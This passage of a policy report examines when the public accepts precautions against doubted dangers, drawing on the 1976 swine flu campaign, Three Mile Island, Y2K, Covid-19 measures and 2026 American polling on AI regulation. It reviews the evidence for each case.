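No case of the new virus appeared outside the Fort Dix outbreak. Vaccination cannot explain this, because the virus had failed to spread for months before the campaign began and three-quarters of Americans never had the vaccine. The warning was a false alarm, although this does not prove that it was unreasonable in March. One of the government's advisers had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread. Health officials feared that if they waited, an epidemic would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. But stockpiling would have avoided exposing 45 million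 people to the risk of a side effect for no benefit.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, mechanical faults and human errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The next day Governor Richard Thornburgh said there was "no cause for alarm", including for pregnant women and little children. According to a news report preserved by Dickinson College, the evidence was that radiation readings had fallen during the day and that only one of seven cows tested had given milk containing radioactive iodine, at far lower levels than after a Chinese bomb test several years earlier.

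On Friday Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 144,000 people left their homes, according to Temple University. The Pennsylvania journalist Katie Meyer reports that some families had packed up on the first day without waiting for advice.

People had good reason to doubt that officials knew how bad the accident was. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that for four days the plant's managers and officials were unclear about how serious it was. Thornburgh's advice also singled out the same groups he had reassured the day before. The parents of a seven-year-old might well have wondered why the air was dangerous for a four-year-old but safe for their child.

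The 144,000 people who left far outnumbered those Thornburgh had advised to leave, but their decision was not foolish. Officials were themselves planning for the possible evacuation of almost a third of a million people, and a few days with relatives was a small inconvenience compared with what people feared. How far their response exceeded the actual danger can be judged only in hindsight.

Leaving home also protected the people who left, whereas a driver who saved petrol mostly helped other drivers. During the oil shortage, drivers protected themselves by topping up at every chance, which made the queues longer. Doubts about the authorities may therefore weaken cooperation while encouraging people to look after themselves, much as Aghajanian and colleagues suggested for mistrustful European regions in 2020.

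### The Y2K computer problem

To save expensive computer memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate ages and expiry dates or stop working. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join its infant class because she was born in "88". The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was alarming because many systems might fail at once.

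Officials treated the Y2K computer problem as real but manageable. President Bill Clinton said it would be "the first challenge of the 21st century successfully met" if people acted properly, according to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion from the federal government.

About a year before 1 January 2000, 59% of Americans told Time and CNN that they were somewhat or very concerned about the Y2K computer bug. On 28 December 1999, 37% expected computer errors to cause major disruption, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. Few people seem to have done much to prepare. When YouGov polled Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, 18% remembered their family updating a computer, 9% withdrawing cash and 7% stockpiling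 supplies.

The Y2K computer bug caused many small faults on 1 January 2000 but no disaster. When YouGov asked people to choose between two descriptions of the episode, 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", and 14% called it a serious problem that had been managed effectively. The youngest respondents had been about five years old in 2000, and respondents could not say that the problem was both serious and exaggerated. Even so, more of them approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled it.

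### The prevention paradox

The fact that computers kept working on 1 January 2000 does not by itself show whether the Y2K repairs succeeded or the fault was never dangerous. Successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Foiled terrorist attacks pose the same problem. Epidemiologists also use the term for measures that benefit a population greatly but each person in it very little.

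Simple arithmetic shows how much a quiet outcome should change someone's mind. Suppose a false alarm always ends quietly. Then

P(real | quiet) = p × q / (p × q + 1 − p)

where p is how likely the person thought it beforehand that the danger was real, and q is the chance that a real danger would have passed quietly.

Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If repairs give a real danger a 95% chance of passing quietly, a quiet New Year should lower that person's estimate only to 49%. If nobody has repaired anything and a real danger would pass quietly only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to 9%.

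When a feared disaster doesn't happen, that is useful evidence about the danger mainly if people took few precautions. The evidence on swine flu is so clear because most Americans went unvaccinated and stayed healthy. After thorough repairs, sceptics who say the lack of trouble proves them right and officials who say it proves the repairs worked are both concluding too much from it.

Prevention that only partly works leaves more evidence of the danger. In an epidemic, some people still fall ill, and a place that acted late may suffer visibly more than one that acted early. The paradox is worst when prevention succeeds completely and everywhere.

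### Were the Y2K repairs needed?

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) looked for places that had taken few precautions. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. Many small American businesses had not prepared either. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and repaired the others after they failed. He had argued this in newspapers before 2000, so he too had a position to defend.

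Martyn Thomas, who had led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, makes the best case for the repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened, but most dangers can't be tested this way. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, no one could get in or out because of the security system. A Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998 and its reactor shut down. The Ministry of Defence found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

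These tests prove the fault was real, but not that every failure would have been a catastrophe. A reactor that shuts down has failed safely, and Chrysler could presumably have opened its doors by hand. One fault that the repairs missed did serious harm. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The hospitals discovered the fault only after a health visitor noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

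Thomas also explains why countries that started late escaped. Early starters had paid to develop repair tools that cut the cost of fixing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few pennies, and had pressed suppliers to correct their products. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that suppliers released software corrections worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves. Italy also spent money on Y2K, about $97 for every telephone line in the country in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Quiggin replies that if late starters could use other people's work so cheaply, Australia should have waited too. But not every country could have waited, since somebody had to do the work first.

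*The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) offers evidence from before the outcome was known. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the committee that examined systems across Cambridge University's more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. These ranged from medical laboratories to catering services, much like a large collection of small and medium-sized businesses. Some equipment would have failed unless it was fixed or replaced, but none of the faults would have seriously harmed the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. If an electronic entry system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

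Anderson was less confident about large companies, especially banks, whose central systems might take too long to repair after a failure. Cambridge also benefited from fixes made by its suppliers, so its experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the whole national effort justified but admitted some surprise at how little had gone wrong abroad. The committee reported that testing in late 1999 had cut the predicted failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, from 2–3% to 0.001%. It warned that many failures would never become public because companies had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

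The repairs to large and critical systems were probably necessary, because the tests had found real faults in large organisations' systems and those organisations could not easily have worked by hand for weeks. Much of the checking elsewhere was probably unnecessary, since small organisations usually had a workaround.

Quiggin has a convincing explanation for the excess. A manager who recommended waiting would have gained little by being right and might have been sued if something broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything was safe, because the repairs could be credited if nothing broke. Officials deciding whether to keep an airport security rule face a similar choice.

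### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected politicians may have more incentive to spend on disaster relief than on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, federal relief spending had grown thirteenfold since 1988 while preparedness spending had stayed flat.

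The finding shows what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. People whose house has flooded know that their relief cheque came from the government, but those whose house stayed dry may never learn that there was a drainage project, let alone which party paid for it.

Later research supports this distinction. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 article by Sarah Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. The two results can both be true, because people may value preparedness when someone brings it to their attention and still forget it at an election after several years without a flood. Politicians who prevent disasters could then win more credit by publicising the work, but publicity may not be enough. Most Americans remember the Y2K repairs as a waste,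 although they were among the most publicised in history.

The two incentives can also act together. Y2K had a fixed date and a recognisable fault, so anyone who neglected it could expect blame within months. A flood may come next spring or in thirty years, so an official who fails to prepare for it may have left office by the time it happens.

### What made a doubted danger credible?

Independent measurement helped where people could check the specific thing they feared. Cambridge's suppliers had answered questions about Y2K with evasive letters that promised nothing, so the university's own inventory was much more useful. Its finding of little danger is more believable because departments had an interest in finding faults, which could justify new equipment. One department asked for a new microwave oven. At Three Mile Island, the readings showed how much radiation had escaped by Thursday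 afternoon, but people needed to know what the reactor would do on Friday, which the readings could not show.

A statement is also more believable when the speaker has something to lose by making it. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he was "one of the culprits who created this problem", having written such programs himself. In 1996, Anderson was worried enough that the danger influenced his decision to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. Three years later, he contradicted his own warnings by writing that there was little to fear. By then the well had broken, and he had not bothered to fix it. In January 1974, by contrast, the oil companies were profiting from the shortage they described.

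Agreement among rivals can reassure people that a warning is not a partisan trick. Salk and Sabin, who had long disagreed about polio vaccines, appeared together at President Ford's press conference, and a Republican and a Democrat jointly led the Senate's Y2K committee. In a seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues, joint and expert sponsors won broader support for Covid-19 plans, which suggests that agreement among rivals should help. But agreement is weaker evidence when all the rivals profit from the same conclusion, as competing Y2K consultants did. Salk and Sabin's appearance also did not stop people from suspecting Ford's motives, perhaps because it took place at his own press conference in an election year.

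Nobody in these cases tested whether such signals changed the public's mind, and an honest correction may never reach most people. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 received enormous coverage, but once he had measurements showing that the danger was small, journalists found them boring.

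## Which features help emergency measures keep support?

A government can choose how to design a restriction and how its officials behave while the restriction lasts, though it can do little to make an unseen danger visible. Researchers have tested some of the advice about design and conduct, mostly by asking people what they would approve of or do, and less often by measuring what people did.

### Leaders who follow their own rules

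On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings had travelled 420 km to a family estate during lockdown with his wife, who had suspected Covid-19, and their child. Other officials had broken the rules too, but he was the first not to apologise and resign immediately.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analysed 220,755 weekly survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales, collected between late April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, and those in Scotland and Wales rated their own devolved governments. In England, average confidence fell by about 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to The London Economic. Confidence did not fall comparably in Scotland or Wales.

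In England, confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine did not fall, so people had not simply become more pessimistic about everything. Confidence in the government had dropped earlier in May, when it announced a staged reopening, but had since steadied. The steepest decline came around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. The government's defence of the journey may therefore have done as much damage as the journey itself. Confidence had still not recovered by 17 June.

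The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Reported adherence to the guidelines was declining before the news broke. Over the next three weeks it declined faster in England, and the gap with Scotland and Wales grew. But England was also reopening sooner, which leaders in Scotland and Wales had called risky and premature. Some people in England may have become less careful because the government seemed to be saying that the worst was over.

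*Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2021) used the same survey to follow 51,600 adults between April and June. People reported slightly higher compliance after their confidence in the government rose above their own usual level. The link was too small for a 0.4-point fall in confidence to predict a large fall in compliance by itself. Less compliant people answered fewer of the weekly surveys, so the study may have missed some who gave up on the rules.

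How long the affair mattered is less clear. Twenty-eight weeks into the survey, confidence in England was well below its level at the start of lockdown. Fancourt told the Nuffield Foundation that mismanagement and high case numbers could explain the loss, and that scandals such as the Cummings journey may have contributed. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the affair might have been a "last straw", since trust was already lower in England. Some people remembered it as a turning point. One respondent quoted in *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19* wrote that people who had obeyed the rules "were not considered the same as those with influence". Levi's theory of contingent consent predicts this kind of resentment.

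Hallett's November 2025 report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, as summarised by the BBC, found that rule-breaking by politicians and their advisers undermined confidence in their decisions and significantly increased the risk that people would not follow the rules. The report cites polling from the time of the Downing Street party revelations, in which almost half of respondents said they were unlikely to keep to Christmas restrictions because of the parties, though angry people may threaten more disobedience than they carry out. King's College London's *Trust in government fell in second year of Covid* (February 2022) reported that trust in the government had fallen, but that half of people felt the pandemic had taught them why rules must be followed, even those that limit freedom.

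All of this evidence concerns leaders who broke the rules. It does not show that a government gains support when its leaders obey the rules, which people may take for granted.

### Replacing lost pay

Bodas and Peleg (2020), in *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, asked each Israeli respondent twice whether they would isolate for two weeks if a medical official told them to, first assuming the state would replace lost wages and then assuming it would not. *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling* (Bodas, Wine and Peleg, 2023) reports a third survey, from January 2022. Each survey questioned a different sample of 500 to 560 people.

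| Survey | Would isolate with pay | Would isolate without pay | High trust in health instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 94% | Under 57% | 53% |
| March 2020 | 95.5% | 71% | 75% |
| January 2022 | 81% | 38% | 25% |

Between March 2020 and January 2022, trust fell sharply. Willingness to isolate without pay fell by 33 percentage points, while willingness to isolate with pay fell by less than half as much. Pay may therefore matter most when people no longer trust the authorities or worry much about the disease. Vaccination and a milder variant had also made the disease less dangerous by then, so the fall in trust cannot explain the whole difference.

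The question probably exaggerated the effect of money. People who have just heard that the state will pay may feel invited to object when they are then asked about isolating without pay. In February 2020, only about 11% said they would refuse to isolate without pay, and most of the others who changed their answer were undecided. In Bodas and Peleg's first two surveys combined, 20% of unemployed people and 37% of employed people were unwilling to isolate without compensation or unsure about it. The unemployed people had no wages to lose, so some of that 20% may have been expressing a view about what the state owes people who isolate.

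Better evidence comes from the United States, where a law passed in March 2020 gave many workers two weeks of emergency sick pay for reasons related to Covid-19. In *COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten The Curve*, Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth compared how reported cases changed in states where workers gained this right and in states where they already had paid sick leave. Ziebarth estimated that the law prevented 400 cases a day in each state that gained sick pay, or about 15,000 a day across the country, according to Marketplace's *Paid sick leave prevents thousands of COVID cases daily, study says* (2020).

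The states with earlier sick-pay laws may have differed in other ways that affected the epidemic, and the study counted infections rather than people staying at home. But it does not rely on what people say they would do, and its result fits both the Israeli answers and the British evidence that people went out because they needed to work. Patel, Fernandes and Sridhar (2021), in *Maximising public adherence to COVID-19 self-isolation in Europe*, recommend practical help as well as money.

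These studies provide evidence about compliance, but none measured whether compensation makes people approve of a restriction. It may do so, just as fair shares helped rationing keep public support.

### Candour about drawbacks

Admitting a measure's drawbacks may put people off it, but hiding them may damage trust in officials when the truth comes out. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested both possibilities in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, comparing vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features.

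Being open about the vaccine's bad features lowered acceptance of it but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. A government therefore gains little from being vague, but it may have to give up some immediate support for a measure to keep people's trust.

Authorities can be candid by presenting evidence in a balanced way, as well as by sharing bad news. In a British trial from April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, some people read a message meant to persuade them to get vaccinated and others read a balanced account of the evidence. Overall, readers found the balanced account no less trustworthy than the persuasive message, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

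Many people who doubted the vaccines said they wanted more openness. Of 763 vaccine-hesitant people surveyed for *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians talked about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of this group blamed incomprehensible messages, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are not always right about why they hold an opinion, so these answers cannot show that franker messages would have persuaded them.

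The main argument for candour is that the trust officials keep today should help them when they next ask for a sacrifice. This benefit is plausible but unproven, because the experiments by Petersen and colleagues compared reactions to messages and did not follow people through a later emergency. The messages were also about a vaccine rather than a restriction. People can decline a vaccine after reading about a side effect, but a business owner has to follow a closure order even after reading that the evidence for it is uncertain.

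### Expiry dates

Emergency laws often include a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Legal scholars have long assumed that such clauses make harsh measures easier to accept. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, tested this in three 2016 experiments with Jewish Israelis. They described a policy that would let the security service use physical means to interrogate Jewish terrorism suspects, and varied how long the policy would last.

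In the first experiment, 60.2% approved of a new policy when it was temporary and 55.0% when it was permanent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 240 people answered about a new policy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The second experiment had more people in each group and found almost no difference. In that experiment, 53.3% approved of the policy when it was to last six months and 52.6% when it had no stated limit.

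In the third experiment, people saw all the options side by side, and 43.8% chose a temporary version, 17.5% chose the permanent one and 38.7% rejected the policy. The length seemed to matter less than its place in the list. One year was the choice of 12.6% of people when six months was the shortest option, compared with 32.5% when one year was the shortest. An expiry date may therefore win support as a compromise between doing nothing and acting permanently, but only if people have the permanent version in mind.

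People were also more willing to extend the policy than to introduce it. Approval was 74.8% when the policy was already in force and 59.2% when it was new, and it did not differ significantly between policies that had been in force for six months and for five years. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the higher approval for extensions to a preference for the status quo, although people may also have assumed that an existing policy had worked. A measure approved as temporary may therefore become easy to renew. However, few respondents expected to face an interrogation themselves, and people who have spent six months unable to visit their parents may feel differently about an extension.

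Americans reacted in much the same way to expiry dates on ordinary laws. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly gave 1,639 adults descriptions of laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some laws had no expiry date, some had a fixed one, and others would expire depending on an evaluation of their results. Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. The clauses made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

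These null results seem to conflict with research on lockdowns. *Public acceptance of Covid-19 lockdown scenarios* (2021) examined how Germans reacted to distancing rules that varied in length, strictness and flexibility. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* reports that length reduced acceptance the most in that study. It also describes a Spanish survey in which people were less willing to stay confined the longer the confinement was to last.

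The most likely explanation is that people care much more about how long they personally have to make sacrifices than about how long a law stays in force. If so, promising that a lockdown will last four weeks should increase support at the start. But the German and Spanish studies used hypothetical lockdowns, so they cannot show what happens when the government breaks that promise and asks for four more weeks.

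### Legislative approval and conditions for lifting a measure

*Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski, 2021) studied more than 8,000 American adults during the pandemic and found no evidence that they judged policies differently when the president acted alone. The severity of the pandemic where people lived made no difference either, but their party and ideology strongly predicted which policies they liked. Tyler's work on procedural justice suggests that fair procedures make people feel obliged to obey, which would lead us to expect more support for a rule passed by a legislature than for the same rule imposed by a president.

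This does not refute Tyler's theory, which is largely about how officials treat the people they deal with directly. Agreement between parties can also still build support, but a vote that passes on party lines follows the procedure without securing that agreement. In the seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues, a plan from both sides won broader support than a plan from one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls for more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers and for laws that are easy to understand. The announcement offers no evidence that scrutiny would raise public support, though members of parliament may catch a bad rule before it does harm. Clear laws help compliance more directly, because people cannot follow a rule they misunderstand.

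The Inquiry also found that none of the four UK governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the first lockdown. Telling people what has to happen before a restriction ends, such as hospital admissions falling below a stated number, seems sensible, but none of these experiments compared the same restriction with and without such a condition. In the closest test, by Underhill and Ayres, a law whose expiry depended on an evaluation was no more popular than the others.

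In *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany*, Krauth, Oedingen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,020 people in Germany to choose between pairs of plans for leaving lockdown in late April 2020. Each plan combined reopening dates for schools and restaurants with other features, such as a contact-tracing app and the likely unemployment rate, so the choices showed which features people would give up for others. Respondents cared most about avoiding a compulsory app and having enough intensive care beds.

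About 46% of the sample wanted schools and restaurants to reopen quickly and cared about unemployment but not about overloaded hospitals. The other 54% preferred to wait and cared about overloaded hospitals but not about unemployment. A condition based on hospital beds would have made sense to the second group but little sense to the first, who also trusted institutions less and thought the virus less dangerous. People who know what condition will end a restriction can still disagree about when it should end.

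### Ranking the features

The table ranks the features by how strong the evidence is that they help a measure keep support or compliance.

| Rank | Feature | Trust or support | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replacing lost pay | Not measured | Higher stated willingness in surveys across two years, and fewer infections after an American sick-pay law |
| 2 | Leaders obeying their own rules | Confidence fell within days of a breach and had not recovered weeks later | Reported adherence declined faster over three weeks, perhaps partly for other reasons |
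| 3 | A short period of restriction | Higher acceptance of hypothetical lockdowns | Higher stated willingness only |
| 4 | Candour about drawbacks | More trust but less acceptance | Not measured |
| 5 | An expiry date in the law | No clear effect alone, but some appeal as a compromise | Not measured |
| 6 | Clear conditions for lifting the measure | No direct test | No direct test |
| 7 | Legislative approval | No effect in a large experiment | Not measured |

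Compensation ranks first because it is the only feature supported by evidence other than self-reports. Candour has the best experimental evidence and would rank higher if the aim were to preserve trust, but in those experiments it reduced acceptance of the measure itself. Exit conditions rank above legislative approval only because they have not been tested, whereas Lowande and Rogowski looked for an effect of legislative approval and did not find one.

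## What restrictions on AI does the public support now?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and many say they would accept slower development to get them. Few of the rules in these polls exist yet, so the answers cannot show whether people would still support a rule, or comply with it, once it affected them.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most adults (86%) supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down, in addition to the 30% who wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

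Fear of AI escaping control may explain only part of this support. In the poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about harm by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Many of those who want safety standards may be thinking mainly of criminals or hostile governments.

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

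Other polls found larger or smaller shares saying that AI is moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) cites a figure of 71% from a YouGov poll in May. In September, only half of 1,502 registered voters said so in a poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. A group that wants to show public concern about AI had no obvious reason to produce a low figure, so the difference probably comes from the wording or the sample.

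In July, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, supported creating a new federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce regulations.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human thinking. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it before the November midterm elections. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

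Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) had reported a similar result. Of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, 16% were opposed, and 17% were not sure. Verasight's question attributed the idea to "some experts". Common Dreams does not say whether the later question mentioned Sanders, whose name could have put off some Republicans.

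### How the alternatives change the answer

A yes-or-no question about a pause cannot show whether people would prefer something milder. On 10 and 11 June, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that favours binding rules for advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The table shows some results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The remaining respondents were not sure.

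| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

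These answers are consistent, because the majority preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no rules. But support for a ban fell from 63% of voters to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either figure for nearly the same policy. Some of the 68% who backed the Sanders-Casar bill might also have chosen standards without a pause if the pollster had offered that option.

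Poll questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, show the same effect. Support for a local ban was 19 points lower when the alternative came with safeguards, although the ban was worded identically both times. Those safeguards included job protections such as retraining for workers, so part of their appeal may have had little to do with AI safety.

The institute's own views may have influenced the options. It says it presented each policy alongside its strongest objection. But the standards explicitly included preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Given those descriptions, few people were likely to choose no regulation. The institute also recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC drew its sample from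 a randomly selected panel.

People can also seem to support a ban when they only have to agree with a statement, rather than choose between policies. In the institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is also a conditional ban, but it would begin at a higher level of AI ability than the ban that only 21% preferred to standards.

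Wording had less effect on support for federal oversight in general, which ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The evidence that the public wants some mandatory oversight is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it wants a ban.

### Do Democrats and Republicans agree?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% of adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, but the majority was much larger among Democrats.

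Voters in both parties also put safety first when choosing between broad priorities. In May, 80% of 1,002 registered voters wanted regulation to favour protecting the public over promoting innovation, according to *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026). In mid-September, 76% of 1,007 likely voters in *Trump and AI* (2026) said they put safety before innovation. The table compares the parties' answers in these polls and the earlier ones.

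| Position | Month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | June | 82% | 77% |
| Protecting the public rather than promoting innovation | May | 83% | 77% |
| Controls on exporting AI to adversaries | June | 61% | 72% |
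| Coordinating AI rules with other countries rather than acting alone | May | About 60% | About 40% |
| Approve of President Donald Trump's handling of AI | September | 4% | 40% |

Partisan gaps are small on general principles. They are larger when a question invites people to judge the government, which Republicans currently lead, and largest when the question names Trump. Wording also affects the gap on international cooperation. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour, a gap of six points. The gap was about 20 points in the Fox News poll, which used the phrase "other countries" and offered acting independently as the alternative.

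In its first survey of the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes this 65-point gap as the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The gap on AI regulation is still far larger than any partisan gap over the AI policies themselves.

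Many Republicans have not yet formed a view of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 42% were not sure whether they approved of his handling of it, although only 6% of independents and almost no Republicans were unsure about his performance as president. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first, but more thought Trump prioritised innovation (42%) than safety (28%). They may therefore agree with Democrats partly because they have paid little attention to Trump's opposition to slowing AI down.

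### How firm are these views?

People can sincerely support a policy without caring much about it. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name in their own words the country's most important problem. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in any month from March to September 2026. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership.

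This question may understate concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "jobs". But AI also came last when voters in the poll for Bores's organisation chose the issues they cared about from a list of 13 (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). On election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

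In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI. A preference about an issue that someone ranks thirteenth is unlikely to decide their vote.

None of these polls mentioned a personal drawback. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower development, and in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Those drawbacks fall on an industry or a nation. A pollster could instead ask whether people would accept a higher bill or the loss of a program they use at work. Support may not last once people face such drawbacks, as the American experience with year-round daylight saving time in 1974 suggests.

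About a third of the people in Annenberg's summer survey had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. These frequent users would probably be the first to notice a restriction, but 63% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it at all. Frequent users therefore support regulation nearly as much as everyone else, at least when they aren't told what they might lose.

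Repeated surveys suggest that people are not answering at random. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Their answers about AI's likely impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, almost the same as their answers about how often they used AI (0.66). The share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which was not a statistically significant change.

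Views can still shift within a year or two. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share rose most among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

Polls also differ on which age group worries most. Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The questions differed, and one poll covered adults while the other covered likely voters. The age breakdowns are much less reliable than the overall majorities.

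### Who do people trust to restrict AI?

Americans have little trust in the companies that would have to follow the rules. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among Republicans, that share fell from 41% to 35%.

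They do not trust politicians much either. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. *Trump and AI* found 19% approval, but 29% of respondents said they were not sure.

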